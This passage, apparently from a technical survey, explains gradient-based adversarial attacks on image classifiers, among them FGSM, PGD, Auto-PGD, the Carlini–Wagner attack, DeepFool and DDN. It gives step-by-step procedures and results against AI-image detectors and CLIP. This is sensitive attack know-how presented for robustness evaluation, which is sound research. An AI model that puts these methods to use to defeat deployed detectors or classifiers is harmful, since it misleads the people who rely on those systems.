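Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this calculation. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but its effect on a linear score does, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. FGSM's success supported this argument. With ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 test images and assign the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

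Later measurements count against a strict version of this explanation. Many networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a straight line through an image crosses from one piece to the next. An image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction, so the network was less linear in the direction of the attack. FGSM can still work in such a network because it only needs most of the gradient's signs to remain useful over the length of the step. Researchers have also proposed explanations that have more to do with the training data than with linearity.

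Taking only one step limits the attack, though. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget of 2/255. Raising the budget to 32/255 made almost no further difference, and accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the images either.

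### Projected gradient descent

A single-step attack can overshoot when the budget is large. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by 10δ − 100δ², and the budget is 0.1. The gradient at the original image is positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.1, which leaves the loss unchanged. The best change is 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.25. An attack that moves by 0.02 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move reaches 0.04 in two steps, which raises the loss by 0.24.

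Kurakin and colleagues built their "basic iterative method" on this idea. It starts at the original image and changes every value by 1/255 in each step. For a budget of ε/255 they used ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, so a budget of 8/255 took 10 steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point instead and identified the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

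1. Choose a random start by drawing each δᵢ between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current image x + δ.
3. Take a signed step, adding α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back into the budget by setting any δᵢ above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip the image by setting any value of x + δ below 0 to 0, and any above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out or the model makes an error.

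The table follows one pixel value through 10 steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Values are on the scale from 0 to 255. The original value is 250, so the allowed range is 242 to 255. The random start is 247.

| Step | Sign of gradient | After the signed step | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 245 | 245 |
| 2 | − | 243 | 243 |
| 3 | − | 241 | 242 (edge of the budget) |
| 4 | + | 244 | 244 |
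| 5 | + | 246 | 246 |
| 6 | + | 248 | 248 |
| 7 | + | 250 | 250 |
| 8 | + | 252 | 252 |
| 9 | + | 254 | 254 |
| 10 | + | 256 | 255 (edge of the image range) |

The gradient at this pixel changes sign after the third step because the other pixels have also changed, and the effect of one pixel depends on the rest. A one-step attack that followed the first sign would have left the value at 242, on the wrong side. Ten steps of 2 can cover a distance of 20, and the budget is 16 wide from edge to edge, so every pixel can cross it. With 10 steps of 0.5, a pixel that started on the wrong side could not get across, and the attack would be weaker than its budget allows.

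For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the normalised gradient, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than ε. If ε is 0.5 and δ has grown to a length of 0.8, the attack multiplies every δᵢ by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Clipping afterwards can't make the perturbation exceed the budget, because it only moves pixel values back towards the original.

Recomputing the gradient at each step made attacks on ImageNet classifiers much more successful. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four ordinary models with full access to their gradients. FGSM fooled the models on 55% to 73% of images, and the iterative version fooled them on 98.6% to 100%.

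Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which aimed for the class that the model rated least likely for each image. They did this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The targeted version produced errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, and it made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

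### Restarts, momentum and the step size

PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a better point exists elsewhere within the budget. The usual remedy is to run it several times from different random starts and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success on some image, the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds would be 88%.

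In practice the runs are far from independent. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Twenty runs of 40 steps took eight times as many steps in total as one run of 100, but lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 percentage points. To examine why, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, yet the final losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much better point than PGD does, though they couldn't rule out rare points with a much higher loss. Later attacks did improve on standard PGD, mostly by changing the loss function or the step size.

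Momentum makes the steps steadier. Dong and colleagues kept a running total of past gradients and used its sign in place of the sign of the latest one:

total ← μ · total + gradient / ‖gradient‖₁, then δ ← δ + α · sign(total).

The factor μ sets how much weight the attack gives to past gradients. Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is 3, then 2, then −4, in millionths. Plain PGD would start decreasing the pixel's value at the third step. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, then 5, then 1, so the attack keeps increasing the value until the total becomes negative. Momentum hardly matters when the attacker has the model's gradients. With it, the attack fooled the same four models on 98.5% to 100% of images. Momentum helps when the attacker uses the perturbation against a different model.

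*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents FGSM, the iterative method, PGD and the momentum attack as variants of one update. They differ in the number of steps, the starting point, the clipping and whether the direction comes from the latest gradient or an accumulated one.

The step size is harder to choose. In the one-pixel example above, a step of 0.02 takes the pixel from 0.04 to 0.06, where the gradient is negative, so the next step takes it back to 0.04. The pixel keeps alternating between these two values and never reaches 0.05, though it would with steps of 0.01.

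Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose the step size by itself. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget, and looks for a promising region. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they become more frequent towards the end. APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

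- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- it did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found. With ε = 8/255, the first steps are 16/255, and eight halvings would reduce them to 1/16 of 1/255. APGD also uses momentum, with each move combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user chooses only the number of steps.

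APGD with cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The gain was small on average. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most reliable PGD variant.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, dispute that an adaptive step is generally better. In their tests, APGD often did no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes did worse. They agree that fixed steps lead to cycles, but they observed cycles only at the edge of the budget. A pixel at its upper limit might step down, then up, then down again, while the true maximum lies just outside the limit. Without momentum or a changing step size, PGD always makes the same move from the same point, so an attack that returns to an earlier δ will repeat itself and can stop. On models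 that resist the attack, stopping early saved up to 96% of the steps without changing the robust accuracy.

They also found that PGD can fool undefended models in very few steps. With ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet after a median of three steps. Three popular attack libraries would have run all the remaining steps, because their standard PGD didn't check for success along the way. Cinà and colleagues noted that many implementations return the last image they computed, even if an earlier one was better.

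### Choosing the attack loss

PGD and APGD can maximize any differentiable loss, and the choice of loss often matters more than the step size. In Croce and Hein's experiments with the same PGD variant on the 43 models, replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between two logits lowered the mean robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%, a much larger drop than APGD achieved with cross-entropy.

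Cross-entropy fails on very confident predictions because its derivatives with respect to the logits are all close to 0 when p_y is close to 1. The derivative is p_y − 1 for the correct class and the class's own probability for each of the others.

A tiny gradient is a problem only because computers round, since a signed step ignores the gradient's size. For the image (0.60, 0.40), the toy classifier's logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying all its weights by 10, 100 or 1,000 leaves its decision on every image unchanged but makes it more and more confident. The table shows how this changes the gradient of the cross-entropy at the first pixel, both exactly and in the 32-bit arithmetic that most models use. The last two columns are for two other losses.

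| Weights multiplied by | Probability of "cat" | Exact gradient | 32-bit gradient | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | −1.65 | −1.65 | −0.2 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.881 | −3.58 | −3.58 | −2 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.999999998 | −0.0000006 | +0.0000002 | −20 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | −4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 0 | −200 | −0.11 |

In the third row, the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and p_y − 1 becomes 0. The small probability of "dog" is still stored as a nonzero number, and without the "cat" term to balance it, the gradient has the wrong sign. An attacker would then brighten the first pixel instead of darkening it, and would need a budget of 0.2 rather than 0.0286 to flip the prediction in a single step. In the fourth row, the probability of "dog" is too small to store, so the gradient is zero and the pixel doesn't change. The model looks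 robust, but it is exactly as vulnerable as the original.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they ran 100 steps of PGD against it, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which leaves its decisions unchanged, made the attack much more effective. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traced the gradient errors to rounding and to numbers too small to store, and proposed a loss that rescales the logits to minimise them.

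Another remedy is to avoid probabilities altogether. The logit margin, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit less the correct one:

margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the model makes an error, so the attack succeeds once it raises this value above zero. In the toy example, the gradient at the first pixel is −3 times the multiplier and has the right sign in every row of the table. But the value depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could still cause problems.

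They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_first − z_third).

For the toy image this is (1.8 − 2.0) / (2.0 − 0.2) = −0.11, whatever the multiplier. When the model classifies the image correctly, the DLR lies between −1 and 0. The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be used against a detector whose only classes are "real" and "fake". The margin loss and the DLR did about equally well on average, at 50.42% and 50.47%. On individual models, though, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR and at most 5 points better, so the DLR is the safer choice. The losses differed little on models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

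A second weakness of cross-entropy is that it raises all the wrong logits at once, in proportion to their probabilities. This can spread the perturbation's effect over many classes when only one has to overtake the correct class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared the gradients of several losses to show how each distributes this effect. The margin loss acts only on the logits of the correct class and the most probable wrong class. It equals the cross-entropy of the correct class plus the log-probability of that wrong class, which for the toy image is 0.685 − 0.885 = −0.2.

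They proposed using the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival, instead of the difference between their logits, and reported that this loss beat the others on 29 of the most robust published models. Its gradient is a weighted mixture of one that lowers the correct class's score and one that raises the rival's, and the weights shift as the attack progresses. But the gradient also depends on the probabilities, so it would vanish on the overconfident toy model, as the cross-entropy gradient does.

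Some systems have no logits to attack. Demchenko and colleagues studied detectors that have no trained classifier. These detectors pass an image through the autoencoder of an image generator, which compresses and rebuilds it, and label the image fake if the copy is very accurate. The attacker therefore tries to make the copy less accurate. One attack maximised the LPIPS distance between the image and its copy, and the other maximised the distance between the compressed versions of the original and perturbed images. The second distance is at its minimum, zero, when δ is zero, so the gradient there gives no direction to follow. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random δ. Both attacks used 20 steps of size ε/10 and made all three detectors substantially worse at telling fake images from real ones.

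### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

A method that finds harmful perturbations can also supply training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation of each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. In practice, each round runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, and then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples as if they were ordinary training data. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

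Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this procedure solves the two-level problem. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum is the right one to follow if the functions are smooth. Neural networks aren't completely smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments.

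Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary images and FGSM examples. On handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way at a large budget could learn to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and still have no robustness against PGD. They also found that very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

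The table shows how their CIFAR-10 model performed at 8/255, after training with seven steps of 2/255.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |
| PGD on the margin loss, 30 steps | 46.8 |

An ordinary network of this kind reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so robustness lowered normal accuracy by about eight percentage points. Testing the robust model only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 10 points.

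Mądry and colleagues described the min–max formulation as a route to guaranteed robustness. The guarantee would hold if training made the true inner maximum small. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so even when the training loss is low, a better search may find a harmful perturbation.

### Recent results on classifiers

PGD remains effective against new classifiers not trained to resist it. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested 20 detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures. They ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every image a detector had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.00% for 12 detectors and to no more than 1.75% for the others.

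Even before the attack, eleven of the 20 were close to or below the 50% expected by chance, so the other nine are more informative. One of the eleven recognised only one of 1,000 generated images.

| Detector | Accuracy before PGD (%) | Accuracy after PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 93.25 | 0.00 |
| D3 | 83.90 | 1.75 |
| SICA | 82.00 | 0.00 |
| AEROBLADE | 77.80 | 1.50 |
| DDA | 77.55 | 0.20 |
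| PROBE | 76.45 | 0.05 |
| DEAR | 70.50 | 0.00 |
| WaRPAD | 68.90 | 0.75 |
| PGC | 62.75 | 0.00 |

With two classes, every successful attack flips the answer. A detector with accuracy near zero does worse than guessing, because it calls almost every fake image real and almost every real image fake. AEROBLADE, one of the detectors without a trained classifier that Demchenko and colleagues attacked, did no better than the rest.

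Hashmi and colleagues also proposed a detector that tries to recreate an image with known generators and certifies it as authentic only if all of them fail. PGD barely affected it. In one test, they attacked the most promising of 100 generated images and raised its score from 0.0148 to 0.0154, still below the 0.0365 needed to pass. They had to compute gradients through an approximation of a long reconstruction process, so the small effect may partly reflect a weaker attack. They say the result doesn't establish robustness to other optimisation methods.

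PGD can attack CLIP, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2021, as easily as it attacks an ordinary classifier. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and measures how well they match. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for those classes. PGD works without changes because the matching scores take the place of logits.

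*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) attacked two sizes of CLIP with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of only 1/255. On general image collections, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 4.0% for the smaller model and from 83.7% to 4.0% for the larger one. On tasks with finely divided classes, both models fell to 0.3%. The larger model was no more robust on these tasks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reported a drop in accuracy from 62.03% to 0.05% at the same budget, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes APGD.

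Adversarial training helps CLIP at small budgets, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the budget grows. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples with a method called TeCoA had an average accuracy of 17.89% under PGD at 2/255 and 4.40% at 4/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) ran 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 against four adversarial fine-tuning methods, each trained on one collection of small photographs and tested on 15 others. Average accuracy ranged from 2.31% to 8.65%. The best method still classified 43.40% of images correctly on STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, but none on satellite photographs or aircraft types.

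Other defences process each image when it arrives, without changing the model's weights. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares several of these defences against 10-step PGD on ImageNet and four of its variants. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three of these defences.

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-TPT | 50.67 | 39.75 | 25.99 | 18.20 | 10.38 |
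| MAC | 47.49 | 15.65 | 23.03 | 10.73 | 5.03 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 45.78 | 41.34 | 42.97 | 41.50 | 41.84 |

In the first row, accuracy falls as the budget grows, as expected. ReACT-CLIP loses only about four points in total, and its accuracy is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 1/255. It also remained stable under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. But every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so with a perfect search, accuracy could never be higher at the larger budget. The second row has the same problem, with accuracy rising by more than seven points between 1/255 and 4/255. At least some of these searches missed adversarial perturbations, so the true robust accuracy of both defences at the larger budgets must be lower than the table shows.

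## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that makes the model err. Unlike PGD and its variants, it doesn't need a budget set in advance, so it is useful when a tester has no particular budget in mind or wants to compare models across many budgets.

### From distances to a curve

The curve of robust accuracy against budget can be computed from the distances that the attack finds. For each image x, d(x) is the distance found, or 0 if the model already gets x wrong. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images for which d(x) is greater than ε.

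The curves of two models can cross, so a test at one budget could rank either model first. Suppose the smallest change that fools model A is 3/255 on each of five images, while for model B it is 1/255, 1/255, 8/255, 9/255 and 10/255. At a budget of 2/255, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. At 4/255, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε around the value used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that such changes in rank are common. Seventeen models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, and all ten models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking for ImageNet.

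The distances an attack finds are upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that works. If an attack finds one of size 0.5, the smallest can't be larger but may be much smaller. The true accuracy curve therefore lies on or below the measured one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄, which is 1.0 when every pixel is 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of images with a score of zero. The shortest ℓ2 route to it runs at right angles to the boundary, along the weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2):

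δ = −score · w / ‖w‖₂².

The squared weights add up to 18, so δ is −w/18 and its length is 1/√18, or about 0.236. The table compares this change with the smallest changes in the other norms. All three bring the score to exactly zero.

| Smallest in | Change to (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.111, +0.056, −0.167, +0.111) | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.444 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.125, +0.125, −0.125, +0.125) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 4 |
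| ℓ1 and ℓ0 | (0, 0, −0.333, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

The best ℓ2 change alters the third pixel by 0.167, although a change of 0.125 to each pixel is enough under ℓ∞.

For a deep network, the minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget one because its constraint is on the model's prediction, not on the size of δ. PGD can clip or rescale δ to keep it within the budget, but no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point with a different label. Cinà and colleagues add that the constraint on the prediction isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't solve the problem directly.

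### The penalised search of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. For a target class t, they solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation. If c is too high, δ stays so small that the label doesn't change, and if c is too low, δ grows larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c. (The paper describes looking for the smallest c that works. But c multiplies the size of δ here, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that works.)

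Each solution came from L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The penalty would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex.

On one small network for handwritten digits, a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. For a digit of 784 pixels, this corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left an accuracy of 51%. On AlexNet, changes averaging 0.0065 per value, less than two steps of 1/255, caused a variety of photographs to be classified as "ostrich".

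The experiments also included three linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. The strongest weight decay raised the average distance to the boundary from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

The search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that its cost made adversarial training impractical at the time.

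### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the penalty and applied the linear formula repeatedly instead. Their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For each wrong class, divide the gap between its logit and the correct one by the length of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
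3. Take the class with the smallest estimate, and make the step that would reach its boundary if the model were linear.
4. Repeat until the label changes, and multiply the total change by 1.02.

The closest class isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. A class whose logit is 1.0 below the top logit, with a gradient difference of length 2, is at a distance of 0.5, while a class 2.0 below, with a gradient difference of length 10, is at a distance of 0.2. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that dividing the logit gap by the length of the gradient difference finds the nearest class in a linear model.

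The factor of 1.02 is needed because the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the gap between two logits to 1 − 5δ + 4δ², which reaches zero at δ = 0.25. The first three steps bring δ to 0.2, 0.247 and 0.24999. All fall short of the boundary, so the model's answer stays the same. Multiplying the last value by 1.02 gives 0.255, which crosses it.

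DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 1.1 seconds each to compute on a laptop. Those from the L-BFGS attack averaged 2.4% but took over 50 seconds each. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%, partly because it used the same ε for every image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a poor estimate of the distance can be misleading. When they fine-tuned a network on FGSM examples, measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

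DeepFool needs little tuning. The implementation in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) has settings for the number of classes to consider, the maximum number of steps and a stopping rule. DeepFool can't target a chosen class. It also stops once it has crossed a boundary, without checking whether a smaller perturbation would work, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one.

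### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty but chose a better loss. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ),

where z_t is the logit of the target class. The constant c now multiplies the loss, so a higher value favours success over a small δ. The loss is the logit margin, and it stops falling once the target class leads by κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the smallest perturbations, while a higher value produces more confident errors.

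They tried seven losses. On handwritten digits with random target classes, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% longer than the margin loss did, and a loss based on the target's probability succeeded only 55% of the time. The gradient of such a loss is almost zero when the target's probability is tiny, so c has to be very large for the search to make progress; it averaged about a million. As the probability rises, the gradient grows quickly, and with the same c the loss then outweighs the term that keeps δ small.

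To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which can be any number. For example, a v of 0 gives 0.5 and a v of 2 gives 0.982. This lets the attack use Adam, a common optimiser with momentum, without clipping the image after each step. With the margin loss, though, clipping worked about as well, so the choice of loss mattered more.

The four-pixel classifier shows the effect of c. While the score is positive, the penalty is c times the score and the best change is −(c/2)w, which lowers the score to 1 − 9c. The attack therefore fails for any c below 1/9; at c = 0.05, it stops with a score of 0.55. For larger c, the best change is the correct solution, −w/18, but gradient descent may have trouble finding it. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the first step has a length of 0.42, but the boundary is only 0.236 away.

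A binary search can find a suitable value. Starting with a range from 0.01 to 1, it tries 0.505, 0.258 and 0.134, which all work, then 0.072 and 0.103, which fail, and then 0.118, which works. Each trial is a complete optimisation of up to 10,000 steps in the usual settings, so the search accounts for most of the attack's computation.

The ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent lowers that entry while another grows to replace it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry by the amount it exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all entries were below it. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack, found the pixel whose change contributed least to the error, restored its original value and excluded it from further changes. They repeated this until the attack failed.

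They also rounded the results to valid 8-bit images. Earlier attacks had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly affects a change of 0.1 per pixel but can undo a very small perturbation.

### How the attack overturned defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed these attacks to test defensive distillation, which was then one of the most promising defences. This defence trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a "temperature" T, then trains a second network of the same design on the first network's output probabilities, again dividing by T. After training, the second network classifies images without the division. In the original tests on handwritten digits, an attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

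*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped FGSM. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) described a slightly modified version of a standard attack that reached its target class on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks followed in August and succeeded on every handwritten digit and CIFAR-10 image in all three norms.

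The defence had mostly made the gradient unusable. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, the distilled network's gradient usually rounds to zero, as the toy classifier's did when we multiplied its weights by 1,000. L-BFGS made no progress on these networks with cross-entropy, but it worked with the margin loss.

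Distillation did increase the average ℓ2 perturbation for random target classes, from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But a perturbation of length 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, still changes each value by less than 3/255. FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits to restore the gradient, for reasons that remained unexplained.

### Adjusting the allowed size during the search

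The best value of c varies greatly between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits, a range of more than 65,000 to 1. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. Their attack, DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a current length ε and changes it after every step:

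1. Take a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy, after scaling the gradient to a length of 1.
2. If the current image already fools the model, lower ε by 5%. Otherwise, raise it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ to a length of exactly ε, and clip the image.

For the four-pixel classifier, suppose δ points in the best direction and its length ε is 0.26. This fools the model, so the attack reduces ε to 0.247, which also works, and then to 0.2347, which falls just short of the boundary at 0.2357. The attack then raises ε to 0.2464, lowers it to 0.2341 and raises it to 0.2458. Lowering and then raising ε by 5% leaves it 0.25% smaller, so the successful lengths slowly approach the smallest length that works. The attack returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model.

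DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to all four norms in an attack called FMN. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε with the linear estimate of the remaining distance:

ε = ‖δ‖ + (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / ‖gradient of this margin‖.

The gradient's norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack. For the four-pixel classifier, this gives distances of 1/√18, 1/8 and 1/3, which are the exact values in the table above. After the first success, FMN lowers ε whenever the current image fools the model and raises it slightly otherwise, with adjustments that shrink during the run.

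FMN also shrinks δ only when its norm exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales δ to have norm exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders the search in norms other than ℓ2, especially those that favor sparse perturbations. For ℓ0, FMN keeps the ε entries of δ with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero.

### Cost and reliability

Rony and colleagues compared three attacks on ordinary classifiers, using 1,000 images from each collection. The table gives the average number of gradient computations and the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations.

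| Attack | Gradients, CIFAR-10 | Median size, CIFAR-10 | Gradients, ImageNet | Median size, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 36,009 | 0.145 | 21,309 | 0.398 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100 steps, fixed c | 91 | 0.162 | 48 | 0.959 |
| DeepFool | 25 | 0.150 | 41 | 0.266 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.133 | 100 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 0.319 |

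The full Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours on the ImageNet images, while DDN with 100 steps took less than ten minutes and found smaller perturbations. DeepFool had the lowest median perturbation size on ImageNet, but it found no adversarial example for 1.5% of those images and for about a quarter of the handwritten digits.

Carlini and Wagner had earlier reported much larger average DeepFool perturbations, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, than the 0.18 and 0.38 that Rony and colleagues measured. Both teams used the same network designs but different implementations of DeepFool, so some of the reported differences between attacks may come from the code.

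DeepFool did much worse on adversarially trained models. On Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, its estimate of robust accuracy was 93.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The Carlini and Wagner attack lowered this to 73.0%, and DDN to 69.9%. Using the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image gave 67.3%, almost 26 points below DeepFool's figure.

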